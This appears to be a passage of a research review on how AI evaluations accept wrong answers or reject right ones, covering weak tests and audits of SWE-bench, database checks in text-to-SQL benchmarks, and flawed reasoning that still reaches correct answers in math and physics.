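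The original tests used only text passwords, such as "secret". Converting text to text changes nothing, so the correct and faulty patches behave the same for any text password. They differ when the password is the number 123456. The correct patch converts it to text, while the faulty ones leave it as a number, which causes an error when Python tries to start the client.

This is a case of weak coincidental correctness, because the run reaches the faulty line but produces no wrong values. A coverage tool would count the line as tested, and checking intermediate values wouldn't reveal the fault. But calling the 25 patches wrong also requires judging that a numeric password is a legitimate input. Yu, Cao and colleagues summarise the issue as a request only for the switch to PGPASSWORD, with no mention of numbers.

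### Tests that compare a patch with the developers' fix

UTBoost uses GPT-4o to write extra tests, then runs them on the developers' fix and on each patch that passed the original tests. When the patch and the fix behave differently, two of the researchers read the code to decide whether the original tests were too weak.

In one example, a curve-fitting function had to handle missing values. The original test had values missing from both x and y. An agent's patch removes the missing values from each list separately and raises an error if the lists then differ in length, so it fails when only x has gaps. Worse, if x lacks its second value and y its third, the lists have equal lengths and the patch would pair values from different rows without warning.

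Yu, Zhu and colleagues found weak tests in 23 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset, and in 26 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The new tests showed that 170 of the 599 passing patches agents had submitted for the Lite tasks were wrong (28.4%), as were 92 of the 584 for the Verified tasks (15.7%). These rates apply only to tasks already known to have weak tests. When Yu, Cao and colleagues ran UTBoost's tests on 11,041 passing patches from 30 later agents across all of SWE-bench Verified, the tests rejected 105, or about 1%.

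UTBoost also found false passes caused by errors in how SWE-bench read test results. The program that extracted results from the test log misread many entries, and in one case recorded the comment "Regression for #9362" as the name of a test. Correcting this program exposed 64 wrong patches in Lite and 79 in Verified, some of which the new tests had also caught.

Wang and colleagues studied 877 passing patches that three agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. They first ran all of each project's tests, including the files that SWE-bench skips. This exposed 68 wrong patches (7.8%), not counting patches that failed only coding-style checks, such as a ban on trailing spaces. One patch made Django encode session data in a form that an existing decoding function couldn't read, and SWE-bench doesn't run the file that tests that function.

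PatchDiff uses GPT-4o-mini to write tests meant to pass with one of two patches and fail with the other. The tests target functions that lead to the changed code and that the developers' own tests call directly. PatchDiff runs each test 20 times on both patches and discards those with random results. It found a difference in behavior between the agent's patch and the developers' fix in 260 cases, or 29.6%.

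A difference in behaviour doesn't prove that the patch is wrong. The researchers read 77 of the 260 patches and judged 22 wrong and four right. They could not decide on the other 51, because the issues didn't specify the behaviour that differed. For example, one issue reported that the plotting library Matplotlib crashed when saving certain figures. An agent's patch stops the crash but leaves a reloaded figure without its canvas, the object it is drawn on. The developers' fix keeps the canvas available, which the issue didn't require.

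Scaling up the 22 wrong patches and adding the 23 that only the projects' own tests had caught gives about 97 wrong patches, or 11%. If all the undecided patches were also wrong, the share would be about 31%. Later papers sometimes overlook this distinction. For example, Li and colleagues cite the 29.6% as the share of passing patches that are incorrect.

### How SWE-ABS and PROBE build stricter tests

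SWE-ABS first gives GPT-5 the issue, the developers' fix and the original tests, and asks it for new tests that cover unusual cases. The model then checks whether its tests require details specific to that fix, such as the exact wording of an error message, and loosens any that do. Next, the system finds the lines in the same function or class that affect the changed code or depend on it. If the new tests don't run all of these lines, the model writes more tests.

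In its second stage, a model writes up to two mutants of the developers' fix for each task, each meant to be wrong but still pass the tests. For a task about reading data files, the correct fix accepts the word "NO" in any mix of upper and lower case. One mutant accepts only "NO" and "no", the only versions in the original tests. Three language models vote on whether each mutant is relevant to the issue and whether it is equivalent to the fix. If a mutant judged wrong passes, the system writes a test to catch it. If a mutant judged equivalent fails, the test is probably too strict, so the system loosens it.

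Yu, Cao and colleagues still found over-strict tests in 53 of the 500 tasks when they checked the results by hand. In one task, the testing tool pytest crashed when it tried to display binary data. The developers' fix happens to shorten the displayed text to 42 characters, and a generated test required every fix to do the same. The researchers corrected the tests for these 53 tasks before calculating their main results.

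PROBE, the system in *Probe to Generate*, makes the mutants first and uses those that pass the original tests to decide what to test. It applies 32 fixed rules to the functions that the fix changed and asks GPT-5-mini for ten more mutants per task. It then discards duplicates and mutants that a language model judges equivalent. At least one remaining mutant passed the original tests in 385 of the 500 tasks (77%). A wrong patch could therefore pass in those tasks, but the result does not show that any agent has written one.

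The model then tries to write tests that tell the surviving variants from the developers' fix, using only the program's public functions. Li and colleagues keep a test if it meets three conditions:

- The developers' fix passes it.
- At least one surviving variant fails it.
- Rewritten versions of the fix, with renamed variables or a different kind of loop, also pass it.

A language model also screens out tests that seem tied to one implementation. The last condition and this screening together reduced the number of tests from 1,316 to 1,014, which cover 211 tasks.

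Rewriting the fix catches tests that depend on how someone wrote the code, but it can't catch a test that requires unnecessary behaviour. Every faithful rewrite of the pytest fix would also shorten the text to 42 characters, so the bad test would go undetected. The equivalent mutants in SWE-ABS have the same limitation. To expose such a test, an evaluator needs a second correct fix that behaves differently where the issue allows it. Without one, both systems depend on a model or a person to judge what the issue requires, and people in the PatchDiff study often couldn't determine that.

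### How many passing patches are wrong

The estimates are easier to compare with their denominators beside them. The total for PROBE's ten agents is calculated from their published scores.

| Study | What it counted | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTBoost (Lite) | 170 wrong patches | 599 passing patches on 23 weak tasks | 28.4% |
| UTBoost (Verified) | 92 wrong patches | 584 passing patches on 26 weak tasks | 15.7% |
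| PatchDiff study | 68 patches that fail the project's full tests | 877 passing patches, 3 agents | 7.8% |
| PatchDiff study | 260 patches that behave differently | 877 passing patches, 3 agents | 29.6% |
| PatchDiff study | about 97 wrong patches (estimate) | 877 passing patches, 3 agents | 11% |
| SWE-ABS | 2,184 rejected patches | 11,041 passing patches, 30 agents | 19.8% |
| PROBE | 329 rejected patches | about 3,850 passing patches, 10 agents | 8.5% |
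| PROBE | 385 tasks where a wrong variant passes | 500 tasks | 77% |

PROBE's tests lowered the ten agents' scores by 4.2 to 9.0 percentage points. For the eight agents also in the SWE-ABS study, the average drop was 7.2 points with PROBE's tests and 14.6 points with SWE-ABS's, so the choice of agents doesn't explain the difference.

Over-strict tests could explain part of the gap between the two systems. Excluding the 53 tasks whose tests needed correction from SWE-ABS's results reduces the average fall for all 30 agents from 14.6 to 11.2 points, and the share of rejected patches from 19.8% to 15.2%. Even if every rejection in those tasks was a mistake, those mistakes would account for less than half of the gap. Other over-strict tests may remain, because the researchers who built SWE-ABS also checked its tests.

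PROBE also misses a lot. It produced no usable tests for 174 of the 385 tasks in which a wrong variant had passed. When Li and colleagues ran UTBoost on the same ten agents, it rejected 129 patches, only 14 of which PROBE had also rejected. Together the two systems rejected 444 patches, or 11.5%. The researchers checked 66 of PROBE's rejections by hand and judged the patches invalid, with one ambiguous case, but they don't describe checking UTBoost's. Chance variation probably doesn't explain the gap, since three complete runs of PROBE each rejected between 312 and 353 patches.

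Together, the studies suggest that roughly 10–20% of passing patches on SWE-bench Verified are wrong. The higher figure probably includes some patches whose behaviour the issue does not specify.

The chance that a wrong patch passes is higher than this. The 30 agents in the SWE-ABS study made 15,000 attempts, of which 3,959 failed the original tests. If those were all wrong, and so were the 2,184 patches that the new tests rejected, then 36% of wrong attempts had passed the original tests. The same calculation for PROBE gives 22%. Some of the patches that failed the original tests were probably correct, which would make the true chance higher. Any correct patches that the new tests rejected would make it lower.

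No single correction factor works for every agent. SWE-ABS rejected 14% of the passing patches from one agent and 26% of those from another, and the agent that originally ranked first dropped to fifth. In a separate comparison of agents that had only a command line, the tests rejected 21–24% of the passing patches from the top four entries and mostly 24–30% from the rest. This fits the earlier finding from HumanEval and MBPP that weaker models' accepted programs are wrong more often.

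In 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied whether maintainers, the people who run a software project, would merge patches that had passed SWE-bench's tests. Maintainers can reject a working patch for its style or because it would be hard to maintain, so a rejection is evidence of a false pass only if the maintainer rejected the patch because it behaved incorrectly.

### Code that never ran and inputs that agree

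SWE-ABS and PROBE offer some evidence on how many false passes come from code the tests never ran and how many come from inputs that hid the fault.

Yu, Cao and colleagues measured what each step of SWE-ABS added. The first batch of tests lowered scores by an average of 10.3 points. Adding tests for lines that had not yet run brought this to 11.3 points, and adding tests aimed at mutants brought it to 14.6. The mutant step contributed over three times as much as the coverage step. But most of the fall came from the first batch, which both ran new code and tried new inputs, so these figures don't separate their overall effects.

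Li and colleagues examined 77 tasks in which a wrong variant had passed and identified four patterns of weakness. The last column shows how each pattern corresponds to the three causes of a false pass.

| Weakness in the original tests | Tasks | Cause of the false pass |
|---|---|---|
| Too few kinds of input | 43 (56%) | Right and wrong agree on the inputs tried |
| Some paths through the fix never tested | 15 (19%) | The tests never reach the fault |
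| Weak checks on the result | 13 (17%) | The oracle doesn't look at what is wrong |
| Always the same clean environment | 6 (8%) | Right and wrong agree in that environment |

The first group includes tests that tried only one of several security settings. In the third group, a test should have checked that Django's pagination code returned page objects. The test converted each result to a plain list before comparing it, so code that returned plain lists also passed. The password task is in the fourth group because its tests never ran with PGPASSWORD already set.

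By this count, about a fifth of the weaknesses involve code that no test ran, and nearly two thirds involve inputs or environments on which correct and incorrect code behave the same. The share involving unrun code may be higher, because an input the tests lacked might also have sent the program down a new path. Of the 209 surviving variants that PROBE made with fixed rules, 55 replaced a condition with "false", which Li and colleagues take as a sign that the tests never enter many of the branches.

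The agents' mistakes also suggest a higher share. Of the 66 rejected patches the researchers read, 36 failed because of better-chosen inputs. One of these tasks was to convert a fraction to a whole number, and the original inputs gave the same result whether the program rounded or cut off the decimals. An input such as 2.7 shows the difference, because rounding gives 3 and cutting off the decimals gives 2.

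Another 27 patches failed only when a test passed data through several functions. In one task, the fix changes how Django writes special characters in web pages, and a second function has to reverse this before it can turn addresses into links. An agent changed only the first function, and no original test ran the second. If all 27 are like this, the original tests never ran the faulty code in 41% of the rejected patches. The last three patches failed only after an object had changed state, such as when a database query had already run once.

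Unreached code therefore accounts for an estimated one fifth to two fifths of the false passes. Most of the rest probably come from inputs for which correct and incorrect code give the same output, so an evaluator who only raises coverage would miss most of the wrong patches.

### Correct patches that fail

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, mainly because of false rejections and of answers that models had seen in training. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious problems in 59.4% of them:

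- In 35.5%, the tests required details of the implementation that the issue didn't mention. One test imports a function called get_annotation, so a correct patch fails if it uses any other name.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One set of tests covers three separate problems, although the task describes only one.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

These percentages don't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that were hard for its model, and flawed tests make a task hard. The 59.4% is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500. If none of those could be solved fairly, an agent that solved every other task would score about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%.

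Training on the answers makes these false rejections harder to notice. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter called edit_only that the issue doesn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later version of Django. A capable model that hasn't seen the fix fails such a flawed test, while one that has seen it passes. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce fixes or task descriptions from the benchmark.

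False passes raise an agent's score and false rejections lower it, but the two may not cancel out because they occur on different tasks and affect different agents.

### Audits of later benchmarks

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. It has 731 harder tasks in several programming languages, but harder tasks don't necessarily have better tests. Yu, Cao and colleagues applied SWE-ABS to 150 of its tasks, chosen from those that at least one agent had solved. The tests it added rejected at least one previously passing patch in 97 of the 150 tasks (65%), and average scores on the sample fell by 16.5 points. The corresponding share for SWE-bench Verified was 50%, but that figure includes tasks that no agent had solved, which had no passing patches to reject.

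OpenAI later withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro, The Decoder reported. OpenAI audited the benchmark and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. An automated review flagged 200 tasks, and human reviewers flagged 249. The faults included overly strict tests, missing requirements and misleading descriptions. They also included tests that checked too little of the requested feature and so let incomplete fixes pass. The 30% figure therefore covers both false passes and false rejections, and can't be used as an estimate of either. The Decoder adds that the analysis firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

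Datacurve compared the tests in SWE-bench Pro with those in its own competing benchmark, DeepSWE. VentureBeat reported in May 2026 that the company drew 30 tasks from each benchmark and ran ten model configurations three times on each task. A language model then judged whether each patch solved the problem. By its verdicts, SWE-bench Pro's tests accepted wrong patches 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time, compared with 0.3% and 1.1% for DeepSWE.

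The comparison favours Datacurve's own product and relies on a language model's judgement of only 30 tasks per benchmark. The 8.5% is also ambiguous, because it could be the share of wrong patches that passed or the share of all patches that were wrong and passed. If half of all patches were wrong, about 4% of all patches would be false passes under the first reading, while under the second, 17% of wrong patches would have passed.

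## Database queries and data analyses

A database request is often as short as a bug report, but the answer is easier to grade because it is a table. Text-to-SQL systems translate questions in ordinary language into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. In benchmarks such as Spider and BIRD, each question comes with a database and a human-written reference query. The grader runs both the generated query and the reference on that database and accepts the generated query if the results match. Execution accuracy is the share of questions on which a system passes this check.

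The benchmark's stored database is only one test input, however many rows it has. A wrong query passes if that database is in the query's agreement set, which is the set of all databases on which it gives the same result as the correct query.

### How the stored data hide mistakes

*The Stochastic Shift* (Alrashed, Özcan and colleagues, 2026) describes a generated query that left out DISTINCT, the keyword that removes repeated values, and passed because the stored data had no repeats. *Taming SQL Complexity* (2025) gives the example of a query that omits the condition Salary > 50000 and passes because every relevant employee in the test data earns more than that. If the data are sparse, many wrong queries return an empty table, which counts as a match when the reference query also returns one.

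| Mistake in the query | Data that hide it | Data that expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Counts without DISTINCT | No repeated values | A value that occurs twice |
| Uses ≥ instead of > | No value on the boundary | A row exactly on the boundary |
| Leaves out a condition | Every relevant row meets it | A row that fails only that condition |
| Drops rows that have no match in a second table | Every row has a match | A row without a match |
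| Sorts by longitude instead of its absolute value | No negative longitudes | Longitudes of −50 and 10 |

Whether two queries agree can also depend on the database software. *Efficient Dialect-Agnostic SQL Equivalence Refutation* (An and Rigger, 2026) compares a query that uses SQL's built-in average with one that divides the sum by the count. For ages 20 and 21, SQLite returns 20.5 for the first and 20 for the second, because it drops the fraction when it divides whole numbers. For the same ages, both queries return 20.5 in MySQL and 20 in SQL Server. Ages 20 and 22 would hide the difference even in SQLite, because their average is a whole number.

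The way results are compared can also hide a mistake. *Closing the Cross-Dialect Gap* (2026) explains that BIRD compares results as sets of rows, ignoring order and repeats. A query that lists every city five times therefore passes even if the correct result lists each city once, and no change to the data would expose the mistake. A missing DISTINCT inside a count can be detected because it changes the number that the query returns. *ParSEval* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) offers a tool that lets users choose whether repeated rows matter.

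### Searching for a separating database

*SPOTIT* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) searches for a database on which the two queries return different results, rather than relying on the stored data. Its tool, SpotIt, treats the contents of a small database as unknowns. It writes one set of constraints describing what each query returns and another requiring the two results to differ. A solver program then looks for values that meet all the constraints.

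In one example, the first query selects rows with id > 1 and the second selects rows with id > 2. The table has one row, whose id is an unknown whole number x. The results differ only if x is greater than 1 but not greater than 2, so the solver finds x = 2. The first query then returns the row and the second returns nothing. Without an id of 2, even a table with a million rows would give the same result for both queries.

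SpotIt then runs both queries on the database it found, because the constraints don't capture every detail of how SQL behaves. Between 93% and 96% of the databases passed this check, depending on which system wrote the queries.

The search starts with at most one row per table and goes up to five. If it finds nothing, the queries may still differ on a larger database. For example, a query for customers with at least ten orders differs from one for customers with more than ten only if some customer has exactly ten, which takes ten rows in the table of orders. The five-row limit probably mattered little on BIRD, since allowing more than three rows exposed few additional differences in the queries of the one system tested this way.

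Klopfenstein and colleagues applied SpotIt to passing queries from ten systems on BIRD's 1,533 development questions. They report that measured accuracy fell by 11.3% to 14.2%, although the scores in their results table give falls of 10.2 to 14.3 percentage points. The top system, CSC-32B, dropped from 71.3% to 57.8% and from first place to fourth, because SpotIt found that 207 of CSC-32B's 1,094 passing queries (19%) were not equivalent to the reference queries.

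Some of the fall may come from a stricter comparison. In one of the paper's examples, the two results differ only in whether a row appears once or twice, which would not count as a difference under BIRD's own rule.

On Spider 2.0, a harder benchmark, SpotIt also found that 16 of OmniSQL's 46 passing queries and eight of GPT-5's 57 could return different results from the reference query. These counts are probably too low, because SpotIt could analyse only 61% of OmniSQL's query pairs and 51% of GPT-5's. About half of the unsupported queries used window functions, which calculate values such as rankings across rows.

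### When the reference query is wrong

A separating database shows that two queries differ, but not which one is wrong. Klopfenstein and colleagues read a random sample of 50 such differences between CSC-32B's queries and the reference queries. The generated query was at fault in 26% of them, and the question was ambiguous in 10%. In most of the rest, the reference query was wrong.

One BIRD question is about platelet levels above 100 and below 400. The reference query uses BETWEEN, which includes both limits, while the generated query correctly excludes them. The two queries therefore treat a patient with a level of exactly 100 differently. In another case, the reference should exclude two codes for normal test results, "-" and "+-", but a misplaced OR makes it exclude only the first. All ten systems wrote queries that differed from this reference. The generated query shown in the paper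 still passed because both queries returned the same date of birth from the stored data. The pass was correct, even though the evaluator compared the query with an incorrect reference.

Some questions are ambiguous, so two queries can return different results without either being clearly wrong. For a question about how many patients underwent testing, one query counts patients and the other counts examinations. For another question, two comments tie for the highest score, and each query returns a different one.

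If 26% of the 207 CSC-32B queries that differ from the reference are real errors, about 54 of its 1,094 accepted queries are wrong. That is about 5%, much lower than the 19% that differ from the reference, but the sample is small, so anything from roughly 3% to 8% is plausible. The estimate leaves out wrong queries that SpotIt couldn't distinguish from the reference, and any that were wrong in a different way from a faulty reference.

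When every system's query differs from the reference, the reference is especially likely to be wrong. For 36 questions, all ten systems wrote queries that passed on the stored data but differed from the reference. The researchers found a faulty reference in 31 of these, an ambiguous question in three and real errors by the systems in only two.

Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) audited the benchmarks directly in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* and found even more problems. They judged 52.8% of 498 questions in a subset of BIRD and 62.8% of 121 questions in a version of Spider 2.0 to be faulty. These figures include ambiguous questions and wrong background information as well as wrong reference queries. One BIRD question is about enrolment in grades 1 to 12, but its reference query uses a column that also includes kindergarten.

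They then corrected a random sample of 100 BIRD questions and regraded 16 systems. One system, CHESS, rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to first. CHESS had lost points for disagreeing with faulty questions and references, so better test data alone would not have fixed its score.

Wrong references also make it hard to estimate how often a wrong query passes. Calculating that rate requires counting all the wrong queries, including those that failed, but some that failed were probably correct. CSC-32B failed the original check on 439 questions. On 294 of them, at least eight of the other nine systems failed too, which may be another sign of faulty references.

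### Distilled test suites

Five years before SpotIt, Zhong, Yu and Klein proposed grading each query on several databases (*Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, 2020). They chose the databases with a form of mutation analysis. For each reference query, they made an average of 94 "neighbours" that differ from it by one change. If the reference selects people aged 34 or over whose name contains "Alice", one neighbour uses > instead of ≥, another replaces 34 with 33, and a third drops one condition.

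They then generated 1,000 random databases for each database structure and kept one only if it separated the reference from a neighbour that earlier databases had missed. Numbers drawn at random from a huge range would almost never equal 34, so the generator also inserted values from the reference query and values close to them. They kept an average of 42 databases per query. Spider's original databases had missed 5% of the neighbours, while the new databases missed under 1%, most of which were equivalent to the reference. In one pair that the new databases failed to separate, one query selected dogs younger than the average age and the other selected dogs no older than it. Their results differ only if the database contains a dog of exactly average age.

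The researchers regraded queries from 21 systems on Spider's 1,034 development questions. On average, 6.5% of all queries had passed on the original database but failed on the new ones. The figure rose from 3.6% for easy questions to 11.0% for the hardest.

That 6.5% is a share of all queries, so it is neither of the two false-pass rates defined earlier. If a system is right on 60% of questions, a 6.5% share would mean that about 10% of accepted queries are wrong and 16% of wrong queries pass. The 16% is about three times the 5% of neighbours that the original databases missed, which suggests that the systems' own mistakes are harder to catch than one-step changes.

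The true rate may be higher still, because the researchers didn't count wrong constants as errors. Spider's official metric ignored them, so the researchers accepted a query if inserting the reference query's constants made it pass. They also treated every reference query as correct, although at least one was not. It selects cities with a population between 160,000 and 90,000, so it returns nothing on any database.

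Random databases can also cause false rejections by breaking rules that hold in real data. In a table of basketball games, team A wins exactly when it scores more points, so a query for A's wins can check either the recorded result or the scores. A random database might record a loss for A in a game where it had the higher score, and two queries that are equivalent for any real game would then return different results. *SpotIt+* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version of SpotIt that adds database constraints to the search.

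### Altered and newly written databases

An evaluator can keep the data more realistic by altering a copy of an existing database. *SQLoom* (2026) uses three kinds of change to separate two queries:

- It duplicates rows and gives the copies new identifiers.
- It changes values to ones at the boundaries in the queries, such as 2 for the condition ≥ 2.
- It adds rows where one record can have several others attached, such as a customer with several orders.

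It keeps an altered database only if the queries return different results on it and the database still follows the original's rules, such as which columns can't be empty.

The third change matters when a query joins tables. In a join of insurance policies to their holders, a policy with two holders appears twice, so counting the rows gives the right number of policies only if each has one holder. *Bounded Semantic Planning and Deterministic Compilation for Reliable Enterprise Text-to-SQL* (Ai, 2026) shows a case in which a simple join and the reference both return 2 on the stored data. Adding a relationship that shouldn't affect the answer makes the join return 3, while the reference still returns 2.

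Ai also had a model write queries for 38 insurance questions, three times each. Of the 114 queries, 29 gave wrong results on the stored data, and a language model judge flagged another seven as agreeing with the reference only on that data. If all seven are real errors, about a fifth of the wrong queries (7 of 36) gave matching results. But Ai did not run the seven on altered data to confirm the errors.

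SQLWitness, An and Rigger's tool, generates small databases from the queries. For whole-number columns it starts with 0, 1 and an empty value, then adds each number in the queries and its neighbours, such as 19, 20 and 21 for a condition on age 20. It averaged 0.12 seconds per pair on 26,665 pairs of queries. On Spider and BIRD, it separated over 91% of the pairs that two more elaborate tools could separate. It missed the longitude example in the table above because its starting values include no negative numbers. Many of the pairs it separated would also have given different results on the stored data, so its counts aren't false-pass rates.

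Habibollah and Rafiei (2026), in *SynSQL*, had language models write a second database from the question alone. They counted a generated query as correct only if it matched the reference query on both databases. Accuracy fell by 5 to 9 percentage points for five systems on BIRD and by 2 to 6 points for four systems on Spider. It fell most for GPT 5.4 on 135 questions from Spider 2.0, where 19 of the 54 queries that had passed no longer matched. As with SpotIt, some of these differences may be due to errors in the reference queries.

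A second database doesn't help much if its data are poor. OmniSQL's queries matched the reference on 67% of BIRD questions with the original database, but on 81% when a model wrote new data in a single pass, without SynSQL's checks. The reference query returned nothing for 31% of the questions on this new data, so wrong queries probably matched by returning nothing too. With SynSQL's data, the match rate fell to 66%, but the reference query still returned nothing for 18% of the questions.

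### Queries with AI operators

Some databases now let a query call a language model, for example to select the film reviews that are positive. Two correct queries can then return different results because their prompts are worded differently. Alrashed and colleagues give an example in which the reference counts nine positive reviews and an equally valid query counts 11.

They tested execution accuracy on queries for two such systems, BigQuery and ThalamusDB. Their percentages correspond to 36 and 15 queries, so the results are rough. The check accepted only 12 of the 37 correct queries and three of the 14 wrong ones, so false rejections were far more common than false acceptances.

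One alternative was to have a language model describe a small database on which the two queries would return different results. The model easily produced examples with repeated values, which exposed the missing DISTINCT. This method rejected all 14 wrong queries but also 12 of the 37 correct ones. Judging the ordinary SQL and the prompts separately worked better, giving the right verdict on 49 of the 51 queries.

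### Statistical and scientific analyses

The rates for database queries don't carry over to statistical or scientific analyses graded by one final number. A query often has to match a whole table, while an analysis has to match only one value, usually within a tolerance. That makes a false pass easier, but a decimal with several digits is harder to match by chance than a small count or an empty table. Analyses also involve different mistakes than queries do, such as choosing the wrong statistical model.

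An analysis that fails to adjust for a variable can still give the right answer if the data are balanced. Suppose a treatment raises a score by 2 points, and women score 4 points higher than men with or without it. If half of each group are women, an analysis that ignores sex gives the correct effect of 2. If 80% of the treated group and 20% of the untreated group are women, the same analysis gives 4.4. An evaluator who has only the balanced data can't tell from the result whether the analysis adjusts for sex.

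To find out whether a correct result was a coincidence, the evaluator has to run the program on other data, which isn't possible if the AI system has submitted only the final number. The new data can be artificial, with a known effect built in, so the evaluator doesn't have to rely on another analyst's reference answer.

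## Mathematical and physical derivations

An evaluator can rerun a data analysis on new data, but a written derivation usually comes with no program to run. The problem states one set of numbers and the grader compares the final answer with the reference, so the method is tested on only those numbers. An invalid method passes if it gives the right answer for them. To test the method on other numbers, the evaluator has to work through it by hand or ask the system to solve a changed problem, which the system may solve with a different method.

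### Six kinds of flawed solution

*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied correct answers from a small language model trained with rewards only for correct final answers. The problems came from four mathematics datasets, mostly drawn from competitions. Four annotators helped sort the reasoning flaws into six types. The last column of the table is an inference from the paper's examples.

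| Flaw | Count | Example | Would new numbers expose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neglected precondition | 34 | Divides by x without checking that x isn't zero | Only if they break the condition |
| Numerical coincidence | 22 | Cancels the 6s in 16/64 | Almost always |
| Generalisation from a few cases | 21 | Tests n = 1, 2 and 3, then states a rule for every n | Rarely, because the rule is true |
| Unexplained jump ("miracle step") | 21 | Writes x = 1003 after some confused steps | Yes, if the model had recalled the answer |
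| Unverified assumption | 18 | Assumes that the largest triangle is equilateral | Only if they make the assumption false |
| Irrelevant error | 15 | Finds x = −5 instead of 5, when the question asks for the absolute value | No |

Changing a problem's numbers reliably exposes only the coincidences and the recalled answers, which make up at most 43 of the 131 flaws. To expose neglected preconditions and unverified assumptions, the evaluator has to choose the numbers with the flaw in mind. A solver who adds up 1 + r + r² + … as 1/(1 − r), without checking that r lies between −1 and 1, is right for both r = 1/2 and r = 1/3. At r = 2 the formula gives −1, although the sum grows without limit. Changing the perimeter can't expose an unverified assumption that the largest triangle with a given perimeter is equilateral, because this is true for every perimeter. The evaluator has to add a condition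 that rules out an equilateral triangle, such as a side of length 5 when the perimeter is 12.

Some problems have no data to vary. One problem was to find all pairs of functions f and g on the positive integers that satisfy a given equation. After two failed guesses, the model wrote down f(n) = n and g(n) = 1 without deriving them, checked them only for n = 1, and declared them the only solution. It also calculated f applied twice to n as n² instead of n. The answer is correct, so someone has to read the argument to find any of these flaws.

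To investigate the unexplained jumps, Mang and colleagues had the model give only a final answer, without working, and collected its 64 leading candidates for each problem. The candidates included the correct answer for 83% of the problems with an unexplained jump and 63% of those with other flaws. In one of the problem sets, answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 different random guesses would include the correct one 6% of the time. The researchers think the model had probably memorised some answers during training. It may also have estimated some, since the candidates for a problem whose answer is 809 included 807, 808 and 810.

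### How often the argument fails

Mang and colleagues also gave 32 problems to four leading models of 2025. They found flawed reasoning behind 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 of Claude 4 Sonnet's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. These rates, from 14% to 48%, are much higher than one should expect on ordinary problems, because the researchers chose problems that are unusually easy to answer correctly with flawed reasoning. The small model had answered each one correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but never with sound reasoning.

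Newer models did much better on problems that nobody had selected in this way. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, collected 237 solutions to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered every question once. Of the 154 solutions with a correct answer, 24 (16%) contained an error:

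- Eight errors were in a line of reasoning that the model later corrected or abandoned.
- Seven were in side remarks that the answer didn't need.
- Seven were slips in arithmetic or algebra that didn't affect the answer.
- Two left the answer without a valid argument.

By this count, about 1% of the correct answers were lucky. In one of the two lucky cases, part of the question was whether a mute on the bridge of a violin raises or lowers a resonance frequency. The model answered "down" on the grounds that an amplitude decreases. The answer is right, but only because the mute's extra mass also lowers the frequency. With only two possible directions, a wrong argument has a good chance of giving the right one.

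The other question asked how many eigenvalues lie below 14 in a theory with extra dimensions. The model wrongly concluded that all the eigenvalues except zero come in equal pairs. The two nonzero eigenvalues below 14 are about 11.79 and 11.85, so the model's count of three was still correct. A limit of 11.8 would have exposed the error, because the correct count would have been two, and a method that counts a single zero and then equal pairs can only give odd numbers.

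In one of the harmless slips, the model included a wrong factor, equal to 1 or −1, in both halves of a calculation. The two factors always multiply to 1, so the final formula is right for all inputs and testing it with different numbers would not reveal the mistake. An evaluator could find it only by asking about one of the halves.

The two studies also count different things. Mang and colleagues count true rules that the model never proved and correct results that it states without deriving them. Yeadon and colleagues looked for the first false statement, and they didn't count a plausible claim as an error just because the model hadn't justified it. Their 1% could therefore miss correct answers that no argument supports. They had also removed multiple-choice and factual-recall questions, which leaves less room for guessing.

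Neither count is exact. In the physics study, human physicists and a pair of debating language models agreed only 79% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, and the lead author had to settle the label for 16 of the 24 flawed solutions.

Results on engineering problems are similar. For *ENGTRACE*, Gull, Safder and colleagues (2025) had experts label every step of 300 solutions from five models. They found 178 wrong steps in solutions with correct answers, and 175 of these were calculation errors. On problems with a specific answer, capable models seem to rarely use wrong methods that happen to work, but they often make small errors that don't change the answer.

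### Errors that disappear in the arithmetic

In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) used artificial word problems whose every step a program can check. This let them say exactly how an error failed to affect the answer, which experts can seldom do. A typical problem gives the number of manatees in a salt marsh and facts about their organs, and asks for the total number of organs. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so only the remainder after division by 23 counts.

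The researchers trained a small model on correct worked solutions with up to 15 operations, then tested it on longer problems. The last row of the table leaves out solutions with errors that a reader could spot without looking at the problem, such as an undefined symbol.

| | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| Correct answers with invalid working | 0.5% | 7.5% | 31.6% |
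| Correct answers whose working looks sound but doesn't fit the problem | 0.5% | 5.9% | 16.2% |

At 23 operations, 377 of the correct answers came from solutions that looked sound but used a wrong quantity in some step. In 234 of them, the step still gave the right value, often because the wrong quantity happened to equal the right one, so these are weak cases of coincidental correctness. Another 119 are strong cases, because the model got a wrong value but later multiplied it by zero. In four, the model never used the wrong value again.

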